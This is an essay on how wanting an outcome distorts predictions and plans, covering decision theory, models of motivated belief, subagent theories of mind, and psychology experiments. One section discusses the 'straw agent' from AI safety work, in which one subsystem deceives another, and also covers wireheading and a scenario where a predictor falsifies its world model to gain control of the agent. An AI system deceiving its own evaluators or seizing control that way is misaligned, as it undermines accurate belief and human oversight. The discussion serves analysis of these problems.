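# How wanting an outcome distorts predictions and plans, and whether prediction can be kept apart from preference

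## Beliefs, preferences and plans: the basic ideas

Wishful thinking is judging an outcome more likely because one wants it. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have all written about the same danger. A mind uses its beliefs about the world to work out how to get what it wants, so if its wants distort those beliefs, plans based on them will tend to go wrong. The danger is probably greatest in planning, because planners predict the results of actions they have not yet taken and usually prefer one of those results.

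To say how wanting an outcome distorts predictions and plans, we need a standard for undistorted ones. The usual standard comes from decision theory, the study of how beliefs and desires should combine in a choice.

### The standard picture of a decision

Decision theory splits a choice into two jobs. A world model, meaning whatever a mind uses to predict what is the case and what would follow from an action, supplies conditional predictions: if the agent did this, how likely would each result be? Valuation is the other job, judging how good or bad each result would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the standard rule for putting the two together. Multiply the value of each possible result by its probability given the action, add up the products, and take the action with the highest total:

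EU(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × U(s)

The expected utility of an action a is EU(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) U(s), where s runs over the ways things might turn out. P(s | a) is the probability of s if the agent does a, and U(s), the utility of s, is a number for how strongly the agent prefers it. The rule is to choose the action with the highest expected utility. It is a rule for how people should choose, and it often fails to predict how they do choose.

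Suppose an analyst owes her manager a report on Friday. She can try to finish it alone, with a 0.3 chance of success, or ask for an extension, which she is certain to get. Success is worth 100 to her, failure is worth 0, and the extension is worth 50. Working alone has an expected value of 0.3 × 100 = 30, which is less than 50, so she should ask for the extension.

The 0.3 in the formula depends on how much of the report remains, how fast she writes and how often such reports have slipped before, while the 100 depends on what she cares about. If a bonus doubled the worth of success to 200, working alone would score 60 and become the better choice, but the chance of success would still be 0.3, assuming the bonus didn't also make her write faster, which it might. Because P does not depend on U, changing U can change which action scores highest but not what the agent expects each action to lead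 to.

The statistician Leonard Savage built this separation into his 1954 theory, which is still the best-known version of the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that in his scheme people desire outcomes and hold beliefs about states of the world, which are a different kind of object. One of his axioms, P4, comes close to banning wishful thinking. Someone who would rather bet on rain than on a home win for a prize of ten pounds should still prefer to bet on rain when the prize is a thousand pounds, because the size of the prize doesn't affect the weather. P4 is a requirement for rational preferences, though, and people can fail to meet it.

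### What happens when desire moves the probability

Now suppose the analyst very much wants to finish alone, and this wish is the only reason her estimate of her chances rises from 0.3 to 0.6. Working alone now scores 60 against 50 for the other option, so she switches to working alone. Her actual chance is still 0.3, so she has picked an option worth 30 over one worth 50 and loses 20 on average. Her choice changes only when her estimate passes 0.5. If the wish had raised it to only 0.45, she would have had a false belief but still made the right decision. The damage therefore depends on how close the options were as well as on the size of the bias.

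Economists who want to represent this have to add something to the formula. Burgh and Melo (2023), in *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking*, let the agent choose her beliefs along with her action. She gains from expecting good things and pays a cost for straying from what the evidence supports. With one common measure of that cost (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another), her distorted probabilities take the form

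p(s) ∝ q(s) × exp(U(s)/δ)

where q(s) is the undistorted probability and δ is the price of distortion. The better the outcome, the larger the factor that multiplies its probability. With the analyst's numbers, a δ of about 80 turns 0.3 into 0.6. Mayraz (2011), in *Priors and Desires*, has a related model in which a payoff affects belief as if it were evidence about how likely the event is. A single parameter sets the weight and direction of this pseudo-evidence, and negative values produce a pessimist.

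The two models give different results for the analyst's decision. In Mayraz's model she acts on her distorted belief, so a belief of 0.6 is enough to change her choice. In Burgh and Melo's model she also counts the penalty for distortion when she compares her options, and with these numbers her belief would have to pass 0.7 before she gave up the extension. Neither model by itself shows that people behave this way. The algebra does show that the influence of U on P is an extra assumption that doesn't follow from ordinary expected-utility reasoning.

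An inflated belief is also hard to detect from someone's choices. An analyst who puts her chances of success at 0.6 and values success at 100 scores working alone at 60, and so does one who puts her chances at 0.3 and values success at 200. Both turn down the extension. In *Belief identification by proxy*, Tsakas (2023) explains that, in general, choices reveal beliefs only if the observer assumes that money, or whatever is at stake, is worth the same in every state of the world. His example is a woman whose husband is paralysed but may recover within the year. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he does not recover. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must think his chance of recovery is 90%. If money is worth twice as much to her when he is well enough to enjoy it with her, the same indifference implies about 82%, and an observer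 who ignored this difference would think her more hopeful than she is.

Savage knew about the difficulty and told a colleague he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". Tsakas proposes asking the woman about a related fact in which she has no further stake, such as whether her husband received the drug or the placebo in a clinical trial, and inferring the original belief from her answers. Because of this difficulty, a bold choice is weak evidence that wishful thinking has biased a belief, so the belief has to be measured separately.

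### Wishful thinking and its neighbours

Wishful thinking describes the judgement a person ends up with: the analyst says 0.6, but would have said 0.3 had she not cared. Motivated reasoning is the process of reasoning in a way that favours a particular conclusion because one wishes to reach it. For example, the analyst might recall three reports that she finished early and never consider the four that ran late. In the theory set out in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), people can reach the conclusion they want only to the extent that they can find seemingly reasonable grounds for it. The paper uses the term more broadly, counting the wish to be accurate as a motive too. The distortion discussed here comes from preferences about how the world turns out or which conclusion to reach, not from the wish to be accurate.

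Motivated reasoning usually leads people to overestimate the chance of an outcome they want, but not always. An analyst who secretly wants a deadline extension may convince herself that there is no hope of finishing by Friday. Her reasoning is motivated, but she overestimates the chance of failure, which she does not want for its own sake.

The blogger srconstantin illustrates motivated reasoning with someone who wants to keep believing they can still catch a train, and so has to avoid checking their watch. They put effort into protecting the belief that could have gone into catching the train. The belief is also fragile, because a look at the watch would end it.

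Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out and favour evidence for what one already believes, whether or not the belief is welcome. For example, a colleague who is sure that the analyst is always late remembers her late reports and forgets the punctual ones, although he depends on her work and would be delighted to be wrong. It can be very hard to tell which bias is operating, because people often already believe what they would like to be true. Kunda recounts how critics in the 1970s used this difficulty against the whole literature on motivation. A student who predicts that she will do well may be flattering herself or extrapolating from a record of doing well, and both explanations fitted the experiments of the time.

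Self-deception, on the minimal definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), is acquiring and maintaining a false belief because of some motive or emotion, despite having evidence against it. The person's behaviour may suggest that she is partly aware of the truth. Van Leeuwen's *Self-Deception* (2013) describes a businesswoman who sees signs that her business will fail, but insists that things are picking up and takes out a loan.

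Philosophers disagree about how wishful thinking differs from self-deception. Some hold that self-deceivers intend to deceive themselves and wishful thinkers do not. They have to explain how a person who knows she plans to fool herself could be fooled. Others hold that self-deception requires no such intention, and Alfred Mele has developed this view furthest. On his account, roughly, a person deceives herself if a motive biases how she handles the evidence, this bias causes a false belief, and the evidence she has points the other way. A wishful thinker differs mainly in having less evidence against her belief. The second view seems easier to defend, and it makes the difference between self-deception and wishful thinking a matter of degree.

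The last case is plain error. The analyst misreads the calendar and thinks she has five days when she has four. Her estimate is too high, just as it would be from wishful thinking, but she would have made the same mistake if she had been dreading the assignment. One way to test for wishful thinking, then, is to keep the evidence the same, reverse the wish, and see whether the belief changes. If it doesn't, desire was not the cause. Nobody can rerun a single past judgement this way, so evidence for wishful thinking has to come largely from experiments that vary what people want.

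### When hoping and expecting properly go together

Some links between wanting an outcome and expecting it are not mistakes. Holding a belief can help make it true, and someone who is going to act can have good grounds for forecasting the result. Both cases are easy to confuse with distorted belief.

The Gifford Lectures, a long-running Scottish series in philosophy and theology, include a discussion of "self-verifying" beliefs, which become true, or at least more probable, because someone holds them. The lecturer's example is a man who cannot manage any important task because he believes he cannot. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the social version as the self-fulfilling prophecy. EBSCO's *Self-fulfilling prophecy* gives the everyday example of a guest who expects a dull party, so he keeps to himself and has a dull time.

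Confidence can raise the chance of success without justifying the optimist. Suppose the analyst's chance of finishing is 0.2 + b/3, where b is her confidence. If she believes 0.3, her chance is 0.3 and her belief is accurate. If she talks herself up to 0.6, her chance rises to 0.4, but she is still overestimating it by 0.2, and 0.4 × 100 is still less than 50. Self-verification supports a belief only when the belief matches the chance it produces.

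Sometimes more than one belief would be accurate once held. Suppose the analyst would have a 0.3 chance if she believed her chance was 0.3, and a 0.8 chance if she believed it was 0.8, and her other evidence doesn't favor either belief. Antill (2016), in *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*, argues that for such beliefs, a reason to think a belief good can also be a genuine reason to think it true. If he is right, preference may legitimately help to settle a prediction in these cases. They seem to be few, since the outcome must respond strongly to the belief itself.

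Forecasts of one's own success are far more common. Suppose someone wants tea, has a kettle and a free afternoon, and predicts that she will have tea by four. This is a good prediction, and her desire is part of the grounds for it because it will lead her to make the tea. A stranger who knew what she knows but had no interest in her tea would make the same forecast. Asking whether such a stranger would agree is a useful check in the other cases too. He would agree with an accurate self-verifying belief once he knew that someone held it, but he would not agree with the analyst's 0.6.

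The forecast can also be written down. The overall probability of an outcome is

P(s) = Σₐ P(a) × P(s | a)

where P(a) is the probability that the agent does a. Preferences properly affect P(a), since people tend to do what they think best, and so they properly affect P(s). The bonus that makes the analyst write faster also belongs here, once "work alone" is divided into working at her usual pace and working flat out: the money makes the second more likely and leaves the prospects of each as they were. If she decides on the extension, the probability that she finishes by Friday drops to about zero, and there is nothing irrational in that. What her wishes should leave alone is P(s | a), the conditional prediction of how each course would go if she took it.

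Philosophers disagree about whether an agent who is still deliberating should assign a probability, P(a), to her own act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi objected that someone freely deciding whether to act should not take into account her beliefs about whether she will. They were criticizing Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which assigns probabilities to the agent's own acts as it does to other facts, and computes P(s | a) by dividing by P(a). Causal versions of the theory do not need P(a), so the objection does not undermine their formula for choice. The distinction between predicting an action and deciding on it is harder to maintain, and some philosophers even treat an intention as a kind of belief.

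### From the formula to the mind

None of this explains how a wish could affect P(s | a). A real mind makes predictions by searching memory, choosing which possibilities to imagine and deciding when to stop thinking, and a preference could influence any of these steps. *Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking Are Compatible* proposes that setting a goal gives people feelings, which they reasonably treat as evidence. On this account, two groups with the same prior beliefs but opposite goals can draw opposite conclusions from the same facts without any error in calculation.

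Storing predictions and values separately may not stop values from influencing predictions. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, an essay on reinforcement learning (learning from reward), describes an agent whose world model and value function are separate structures. The essay also suggests that human brains favour the thoughts they find most desirable. Such a brain could have an unbiased model and still consult it selectively. We therefore need to find out how preferences affect predictions, and whether a mind can prevent this while still planning and acting.

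## What it means for part of a mind to have a goal

A wish could disturb a prediction the way tiredness does, without aiming at any result. A stronger claim is that minds contain goal-directed processes, parts that tend to steer thought or action toward outcomes they favour. Such a part would have an outcome preference, a preference about how the world turns out, which the rest of the person might not share. If the claim is true of the analyst who puts her chances at 0.6, part of her wants to finish the report alone and is pushing her estimate up. When people say that part of them wants something, it usually doesn't matter whether they mean it literally. It does matter if we use that part to explain why her estimate is wrong.

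### What would count as evidence

A process with a goal should persist after an interruption or a defeat, but so do habits. Kaj Sotala's *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* (2019) describes the mind as a collection of subagents, or parts with their own goals. It quotes a 2010 review by Redgrave and colleagues that contrasts goal-directed control, in which an animal chooses actions by comparing the value of the outcomes it predicts, with habitual control, in which a cue triggers the action more or less directly. Rats under chronic stress shift toward habit, and their behaviour stops responding to changes in the outcome's value. So someone who reaches for her phone whenever she is bored may have no part that still wants anything from it.

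It is better evidence of a goal if a process finds another route to the outcome when one is blocked. *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict*, an essay on competing preferences, describes Bob, a vegan who also wants to be a good member of his family. His family cooks him chicken for Christmas. Whichever preference loses, he feels guilty, and the guilt may lead him to satisfy that preference some other way. He might eat the chicken and then donate to an animal charity, or refuse it and make a special effort to be grateful. The essay treats this sort of conflict as a reason to call preferences sub-agents. But Bob could be the one planning, using his ordinary intelligence to serve one preference and then the other, without either preference doing any planning itself.

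The remaining sign of a goal is one-sided resistance to correction. If the analyst were merely too sure of her 0.6, she should be slow to accept both that her old reports ran late and that they had gone better than she remembered. A process that favours finishing alone would make her resist only the bad news. The evidence for a goal would be stronger if her resistance changed form, so that she first found a fault in the records and then, when a colleague answered that point, stopped opening his emails. Persistence, flexible means and one-sided resistance together are good evidence of a goal, but they don't show whether it belongs to a part of her or to the whole person.

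### The straw agent

The clearest model of one part of an agent misleading another is the "straw agent" in *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing artificial agents that are part of the world they reason about. The straw agent has two subsystems. The epistemic subsystem wants only accurate beliefs. The instrumental subsystem wants results, and it uses the epistemic subsystem's beliefs to track how well it is doing. An instrumental subsystem that becomes too capable relative to the epistemic one may decide to fool it.

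The incentive comes from how the instrumental subsystem measures success. Suppose the analyst had a mind like this, and her instrumental part rated plans by the epistemic part's estimate of the chance that the report would be finished. The estimate starts at 0.3. Working through the evening would raise her actual chance of finishing to 0.4, and the estimate would rise to match. Hiding the late reports from the epistemic part would leave her actual chance at 0.3 but raise the estimate to 0.6, so the instrumental part would rate hiding them as the better plan.

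Now suppose that the instrumental part instead scored each plan by the result that the epistemic part predicts for it before any action is taken. Hiding the reports leads to a 0.3 chance of finishing and working leads to 0.4, so the instrumental part chooses to work. Demski and Garrabrant discuss a similar repair for wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing the rewarded task. If the agent uses its current reward mechanism to evaluate the expected outcomes of its plans, a plan to tamper with that mechanism scores badly. They credit the design to Daniel Dewey and warn that specifying the right goal remains difficult. Two parts with different goals therefore need not deceive each other. The incentive to deceive arises when one part gains from what the other will come to believe.

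Demski and Garrabrant concede that treating the subsystems as separate agents with their own goals is "not particularly realistic". In the comments on an earlier posting of the same material on the forum LessWrong, abramdemski and Garrabrant (2018), *Subsystem Alignment*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said he thought a bigger problem was that the epistemic subsystem doesn't get to observe the agent's actions. If it could see that the agent had hidden some reports, it could take their absence as a bad sign. This seems right, but in a human mind these actions would include turning one's attention away from a memory, which a person may not notice herself doing.

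Shah also doubted that parts with goals must be so single-minded. When he writes a post, he aims at a good post and mostly forgets his wider goals, yet he doesn't recheck every word. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, pointed out that engineers already keep subsystems harmless by restricting what they can output. For example, a model that only selects which items to show a user could do little damage even if it were superhumanly intelligent. This suggests that the danger from a motivated part of a mind depends on what that part can affect. A part that can only propose actions threatens accurate belief less than one that also chooses which memories come up.

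The epistemic subsystem could also cause trouble if it became too strong. Garrabrant's extreme example is a superintelligent epistemic subsystem that slightly falsifies its map of the world to gain control of the agent, then uses that control to make the world easier to predict. He called the scenario pretty unrealistic, but it shows how a subsystem's goal of having accurate beliefs can become a preference about the world once the subsystem can act on that goal. People disagree about whether a predictor can avoid having such goals.

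### Managed and unmanaged subagents

Minds might contain parts with different goals because they have to divide up their work. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that builds houses. It needs a subsystem to work on the stairs, but one that cared only about stairs could ruin the house.

The essay *managed vs unmanaged agency* applies this to everyday wants. Someone wants caffeine and settles on coffee, so her mind starts a process whose goal is to get coffee. Then she finds that the coffee machine is broken. Tea would do just as well, so the process whose goal is caffeine switches to tea, and the coffee process should stop. An unmanaged coffee process would keep running, because tea does nothing for its goal. It would push her to walk to the coffee shop and might sabotage other processes to get her there.

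According to the essay, minds have probably developed ways to manage such processes, to varying degrees. They can confine a process to a limited task, shut it down, make it expect punishment for disobedience, or give it blind spots, which are possibilities it cannot consider.

To keep a process away from a few dangerous thoughts, the mind may have to block many harmless ones nearby. For instance, a coffee process that could not think about leaving the house might never work out that the neighbour has a spare machine. If minds work this way, these blind spots are another source of false beliefs, and some bad predictions come from the mind's defences against its own motives. The essay's alternative to management is to trust parts that already value honesty and cooperation, which can think freely because they have no wish to undermine the others.

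The evidence for this is thin and consists mainly of the author's own observations. A commenter who had worked in computational cognitive neuroscience for a couple of decades replied that human brains mostly don't contain subagents. In the commenter's view, the brain can strategize about only one thing at a time, and goals take turns using the same machinery. Goals also compete in the background, but through fairly simple associations. For example, someone who has had hostile replies to forceful comments online may feel uneasy while drafting another one and close the website. The commenter says the goal of avoiding criticism "doesn't have a plan" in such a case, even though it can seem to have outwitted the goal of speaking up.

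Another commenter objected that self-deception is common, and that protecting one's status or ego looks very much like one goal scheming against others. The neuroscientist agreed that such motives compete effectively with accurate self-knowledge, but denied that they do so through complex, multi-step reasoning. In an example from the same discussion, someone who is trying to save money wants a pizza, and feels tempted to buy it quickly, before noticing that it will cost money. Simple learning could explain the temptation to hurry, if slow purchases have tended to end without pizza. A plan to keep the cost out of mind would also explain it, but learning is the simpler explanation, so the example gives little reason to believe in an inner planner.

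### Coherence without a manager

In Sotala's model, no subagent is in charge of all the others. A default planning subagent looks for the best thing to do, but "protectors", an idea from the Internal Family Systems school of psychotherapy, can overrule it to prevent a repeat of something that once went badly. Sotala's example is Eric, who learned as a child that disagreeing with people was unsafe. One protector makes him say yes to every request. This leaves him no time for himself, so he develops another that keeps him away from people who might ask for things. When that isn't enough, a third makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse for breaking his promises. Unlike the parent process in the coffee example, which starts the child process and can stop it, Eric's planner can't overrule his protectors and has no direct access to their goals.

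Sotala calls a person coherent if she switches to a better strategy once she becomes aware of it. People do this when the mind as a whole thinks it likely enough that the new behaviour is better, no powerful protector blocks it, and they have enough slack in their lives to try it. Otherwise they carry on as before. Akrasia, or acting against one's better judgement, is a disagreement between subagents. Some of this apparent irrationality may be reasonable caution. Someone who keeps eating unhealthy food has tasted it many times but has only read about the risks, so some parts of her mind remain unconvinced.

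The account draws on models of the basal ganglia, a brain region that helps to select actions. In these models, different brain systems submit competing bids, and the strongest bid suppresses the others. For example, hunger produces a bid to stay at the table, while fear produces a bid to run away. In Sotala's version, the strength of a bid reflects the probability a system assigns to an action being best, and other mechanisms give extra weight to the systems with the most important concerns. The result is something like an expected-utility calculation.

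This arrangement could distort beliefs without any subagent trying to. A strong push to run might mean that danger is likely, or that it is unlikely but would be terrible. The difference may not matter for choosing an action. But if another part of the mind judged how likely the danger was by the strength of the push, it would count the stakes twice, once in the probability and again in the value. The person would then overestimate the probability of whatever she most feared or hoped for.

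Sotala also quotes a case from Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* in which Minsky used a falsehood to keep himself working. He was getting sleepy over a problem, so he imagined that a rival, Professor Challenger, was about to solve it, and anger kept him going. Challenger had never been interested in that kind of problem. Minsky's explanation is that his "agency for Work" exploited Anger to stop Sleep. It needed a fantasy because evolution removed the direct connections, since a part that could switch off sleep or hunger would soon kill us. If he is right, minds may routinely use false pictures to influence themselves. But again, Minsky may have thought of the trick as a whole person, and there is no sign that he went on believing in the rivalry.

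### Does irrational belief require a divided mind?

Philosophers came to the same question by trying to explain irrational beliefs. Donald Davidson argues in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), a collection that includes his 1982 essay on irrationality, that we can't explain some irrational beliefs without supposing that the mind has parts. His example of wishful thinking is a young man who very much wishes he had a well-turned calf and comes to believe that he has one.

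1. To explain a belief in psychological terms, we look for other mental states that both caused it and gave a reason for it.
2. In wishful thinking, a desire causes a belief without being a reason to think it true. The young man would enjoy believing in his calf, but his enjoyment is no evidence about its shape.
3. We can't treat the desire as a blind physical force, because then the belief would be merely non-rational, like the effect of a blow to the head, and we would have failed to explain what is irrational about it.
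4. The clear cases in which one mental state causes another without giving a reason for it involve two minds. If I grow a beautiful flower to lure you into my garden, my wish causes your craving to see the flower, but it isn't your reason for wanting to see it.
5. So we should think of a single mind as having semi-independent parts, each more consistent than the whole, which can affect one another as two people can.

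Mele's account of self-deception gives us a way to reject the fourth step, because it explains the analyst's conclusion without supposing an inner deceiver or anything like a second mind. She wants to finish alone, and this makes her three early reports come to mind more easily than the four late ones. She then reasons fairly from this biased sample of memories. The memories are her reasons, and the desire only affects which ones she has to reason from. The explanation also fits Kunda's theory, since the early reports give her seemingly reasonable grounds.

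John Heil argues that akrasia doesn't need a divided mind either. His example is Wayne, who insults a student against his own better judgement. *Davidson on Irrationality and Division* reports this argument and disagrees with it. 太田 (2005), in *不合理な信念はいかにして説明されるか* ("How are irrational beliefs explained?"), objects that a partitioned mind seems inconsistent with Davidson's own holism, the view that a belief gets its content from its place among a person's other beliefs. 太田 also argues that motivation explains irrationality more simply. Davidson acknowledged the tension with holism, but answered that it is a matter of degree, since we can make sense of small inconsistencies against a largely consistent background.

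Davidson could also reply to Mele that the analyst's desire still causes her belief without being a reason for it. He draws the boundary between parts of a mind wherever a mental cause is not a reason for its effect, so her mind is divided by definition. But then calling it divided comes close to just redescribing what happened, and he admits that the division leaves much unexplained, including why the parts developed. Mele's account explains more about how the belief went wrong.

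Davidson's account seems stronger for people who believe and disbelieve the same thing at once. Marcia Cavell, who introduces the collection, finds the paradox in those cases and says that simple wishful thinking doesn't raise it, because a person may just come to believe what she wants to believe. The businesswoman who insists that things are picking up may be a harder case, if part of her knows that they aren't.

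### The objection that subagents are little people

Davidson reports an old worry that dividing the mind turns each part into "a little woman, man, or child". If an inner deceiver believes, wants and plans as a person does, it explains the analyst's self-deception only by putting another person inside her, and we would have to explain that person too. The objection applies only to parts as clever as the whole mind. As Demski and Garrabrant put it, intelligence must be "built up of non-intelligent parts", so any explanation of a mind will mention parts that do some of its work.

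The objection doesn't apply to the parts of the mind that Davidson describes, because he says a part doesn't need a little agent in it. He pictures the parts as overlapping territories of beliefs and desires. But without an agent, his account doesn't identify what does the distorting.

Mele's account avoids little people but has a different problem. If desire steers the analyst's attention away from the late reports, some part of her has apparently already identified them as unwelcome. The traveller who avoids looking at their watch must likewise have some inkling of what it would show. The commenter's associations could solve this problem. The analyst has felt bad looking at her record before, so the thought of it now feels slightly bad and her attention moves elsewhere, without any part of her working out what the record would prove. This explanation is less convincing when the threatening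 evidence is of a new kind, though her ordinary ability to foresee bad news might still be enough to make the thought unpleasant.

Most of the ways a preference could distort prediction therefore need only a biased process. If pleasant thoughts tend to last longer, that is enough for reward to favour them. Reasoning backward from a goal requires a procedure that takes the goal as given, but nothing in that procedure has to want anything. Choosing the plan that looks best can lead to disappointment through chance errors alone, even if no wish has influenced the estimates. However, a conflict between short-range and long-range planners would require parts that each make their own predictions.

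The straw agent's deception requires a real subagent, and so does a coffee process that keeps finding new ways to get its coffee. Whether the analyst has such a subagent or just a biased memory would matter to anyone trying to correct her. If her memory is merely biased, showing her all seven reports should lower her estimate. But a subagent that wanted her to work alone would look for another way to keep the estimate high.

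## Experiments on whether desire changes belief

Kunda's theory of motivated reasoning explains how a wish could mislead the analyst even if no part of her is trying to deceive her. The theory distinguishes accuracy goals, where someone wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where someone wants a particular answer. The analyst has both, because she needs to know whether she can finish by Friday and also hopes that she can.

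### Building a case for what one wants

Experimenters give people an accuracy goal by making mistakes matter more without making any one answer more attractive. For example, they might tell people to expect to justify their judgements to others. In a study by Tetlock and Kim, people given this warning wrote more complex descriptions of strangers whose personality tests they had read. They also predicted the strangers' other answers more accurately and were less overconfident. In related experiments the warning helped only if it came before the evidence, so it seems to change how people take in information and not just how cautiously they answer. But thinking harder can also make predictions worse, because people who expect to justify themselves are more likely to let irrelevant details make their predictions less extreme.

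Kunda proposes that people with directional goals, who want to reach a certain conclusion, try to build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They search their memory for facts and rules of inference that support it, and don't notice that they would have found different ones if they had wanted the opposite conclusion.

Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong tested the claim about memory. They led some people to see introversion as desirable and others to see extraversion as desirable, then asked them for memories that showed how introverted or extraverted they were. People led to value introversion recalled introverted memories sooner and recalled more of them. In a related experiment with people already known to be extraverts or introverts, praise for a trait made both groups claim more of it, but the extraverts always rated themselves as considerably more extraverted than the introverts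 did.

The evidence about rules of inference is less clear. Ginossar and Trope used a puzzle in which a witness says that the cab in a hit-and-run accident was green. People learn how reliable the witness is and what share of cabs are green, and they usually ignore the share. People asked to answer as the green company's lawyer did use it, and they judged it much less likely that the cab was green when green cabs were rare. This looks like a search for a convenient rule, but Kunda concedes that the "lawyers" may just have searched harder for any relevant rule. Ruling this out would require showing that people drop the same rule when it hurts their case.

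Evidence limits how far a wish can change a belief. In an experiment by Klein and Kunda, people watched a man get a perfect score on some history questions. Those who expected him to be their partner in a quiz rated him better at history than those who expected to play against him did. The second group also thought that luck mattered more and that the average student would do better, which made his score less impressive. But even they rated him above average, since they had just seen him get everything right. A wish also has little effect when people know nothing that could support the conclusion they want. People usually like a stranger more if they expect to go on a date with them. But Omoto and Borgida didn't find this among white men who expected to date a white woman, perhaps because the men knew little about her beyond her taste in things like food and colours.

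If this theory is right, desire should affect beliefs most when the evidence is ambiguous and least when the probabilities are clear. The effect is less obvious when someone badly wants a particular answer and also has a lot to lose by being wrong. Most researchers assumed that wanting to be accurate would weaken the bias. Kunda suspected that it could often strengthen the bias, because people with more at stake would work harder to justify the answer they wanted. In 1990 nobody had seriously tested this.

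### Why people distrust bad news

In two studies in the 1980s, Jemmott, Ditto and their colleagues tested people for a made-up enzyme deficiency. People told they had the deficiency rated it as less serious, and the test as less accurate, than people told they didn't.

The review *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) describes two accounts of how people respond to news like this. In the first, which it traces to Kunda, people reason differently about unwelcome information, picking the rules and comparisons that count against it. In the second, which it associates with Peter Ditto, people reason more about unwelcome information, accepting good news quickly but looking hard for flaws in bad news. Both accounts could be true. Under the second, even if the analyst were right about every flaw she found in the records of her late reports, she would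 still end up too optimistic, because she never looked for flaws in the records of the early ones.

But people could also distrust bad news for reasons that have nothing to do with desire. Most people expect to be healthy, and a surprising result is some reason to doubt the test that produced it. Suppose a test for a deficiency is equally likely to be good or useless. A good test gives the right answer 90% of the time, and a useless one comes out positive half the time, whether or not the person has the deficiency. Two people test positive. Before the test, the first thought she had a 10% chance of having the deficiency, and the second thought her chance was 90%.

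From the first person's point of view, a good test had only a small chance of coming out positive:

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

A useless test had a 0.5 chance. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives her probability that the test is good:

0.18 / (0.18 + 0.5) ≈ 0.26

The second person expected a good test to come out positive with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so she should put the chance that the test is good at 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.5) ≈ 62%. The two people can therefore see the same result and reach different views of the test, even if neither cares what the result is. The calculation also fits the enzyme studies. If everyone started out 90% sure of being healthy, a negative result should leave them 62% sure that the test is good, and a positive result 26% sure.

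Prior beliefs can excuse some skepticism, but the first person should still raise her probability of having the deficiency from 10% to about 21%. If a second test of the same kind came out negative, she should go back to 10%. But in 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper showed supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and one finding that it didn't, and the two sides ended up further apart. Each side was more critical of the study that went against its view. My simple test example can't produce this result, though a more complicated model might. Even in this experiment, people on both sides moved toward a study's conclusion when they had read only that study and hadn't yet seen a list of criticisms of it.

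To test whether desire changes belief, researchers need to compare people who expect the same thing but want different things. Kunda attempted this in 1987 with an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. This difference appeared only when the article described the risk as serious, and it did not appear among men, who presumably had similar beliefs about caffeine. Both findings make it harder to explain the result by prior beliefs alone.

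Celniker and Ditto (2024) measured beliefs and wishes separately. Their participants said whether they thought a policy was effective and whether they supported it, then rated the methods of a fictitious study of the policy. Some rated the methods without knowing what the study had found, which gave a baseline. Both beliefs and wishes biased the ratings. However, Hutmacher and colleagues point out that people might believe a policy works because they want it to, or want it because they believe it works. In the first case, controlling for their beliefs would remove part of the effect of their wishes.

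It is cleaner to give people a wish at random, which researchers have mostly done with games of chance.

### Does wanting a card make it seem more likely?

People usually expect their own side to win. Before the 1932 presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. This doesn't show that wishes caused the predictions, because the two groups may have known different things about the candidates, and some people may have supported Roosevelt because they thought he would win.

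For this reason, *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) reviewed only experiments that varied how much people wanted an outcome. It also left out outcomes that people could control, such as making tea, where wanting something can be a good reason to expect it. This restriction makes the experiments easier to interpret, but it means they don't directly test people's predictions about their own plans.

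Marks ran what may have been the first of these experiments in 1951. She showed children packs in which 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the cards were pictures. Drawing a picture won a point with some packs and lost a point with others. Before each draw, she asked the children whether they really expected to get a picture. When only 10% of the cards were pictures, almost half of the children expected to draw one if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them a point.

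Adults are less extreme. Irwin repeated the experiment with undergraduates in 1953, and 61% expected a marked card when it would win points, against 48% when it would lose them. The odds were 61 to 39 in the first case and 48 to 52 in the second. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 1.7, where 1 would mean that the wish made no difference. Krizan and Windschitl combined 12 samples of adults, with 841 participants, and got an odds ratio of 2.26. That is about what you would see if 40% of people predicted a card when they didn't want it and 60% when they did.

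Many early studies gave people no reason to be accurate. The psychologist Julian Rotter objected in 1954 that participants may have said they expected a card because nothing required them to separate their expectations from their wishes. Later experimenters told people to be accurate or paid them for it, and the effect hardly changed. The odds ratio was 2.09 with such incentives and 2.31 without them. There were too few studies to be sure that incentives made no difference, but incentives clearly didn't remove the effect.

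The results are very different when people have to state a probability. Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1995) ran four experiments in which people judged how likely a random draw from a visual display or a jar of beads was to produce a certain colour, with an award for the most accurate participant. According to Krizan and Windschitl's review, wanting a colour had no significant effect in the first two experiments, and in the last two people gave slightly lower probabilities to the colours they wanted. Krizan and Windschitl call these reversals weak, though the standardized differences they list, 0.45 and 0.63, are roughly medium by the usual rule of thumb.

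In the nine samples where people rated how likely a chance event was (286 participants), the average standardized difference was 0.01. The plausible range was −0.10 to 0.12, and an effect at either end would be very small. But results varied between studies more than chance would explain, so the average may combine real effects in opposite directions. In one of the exceptions, people could win a hamburger by picking the right card out of ten, and hungry participants were more confident of picking it than those who had eaten. The review also found a small average effect, of 0.20, in five samples that used more natural settings than card games.

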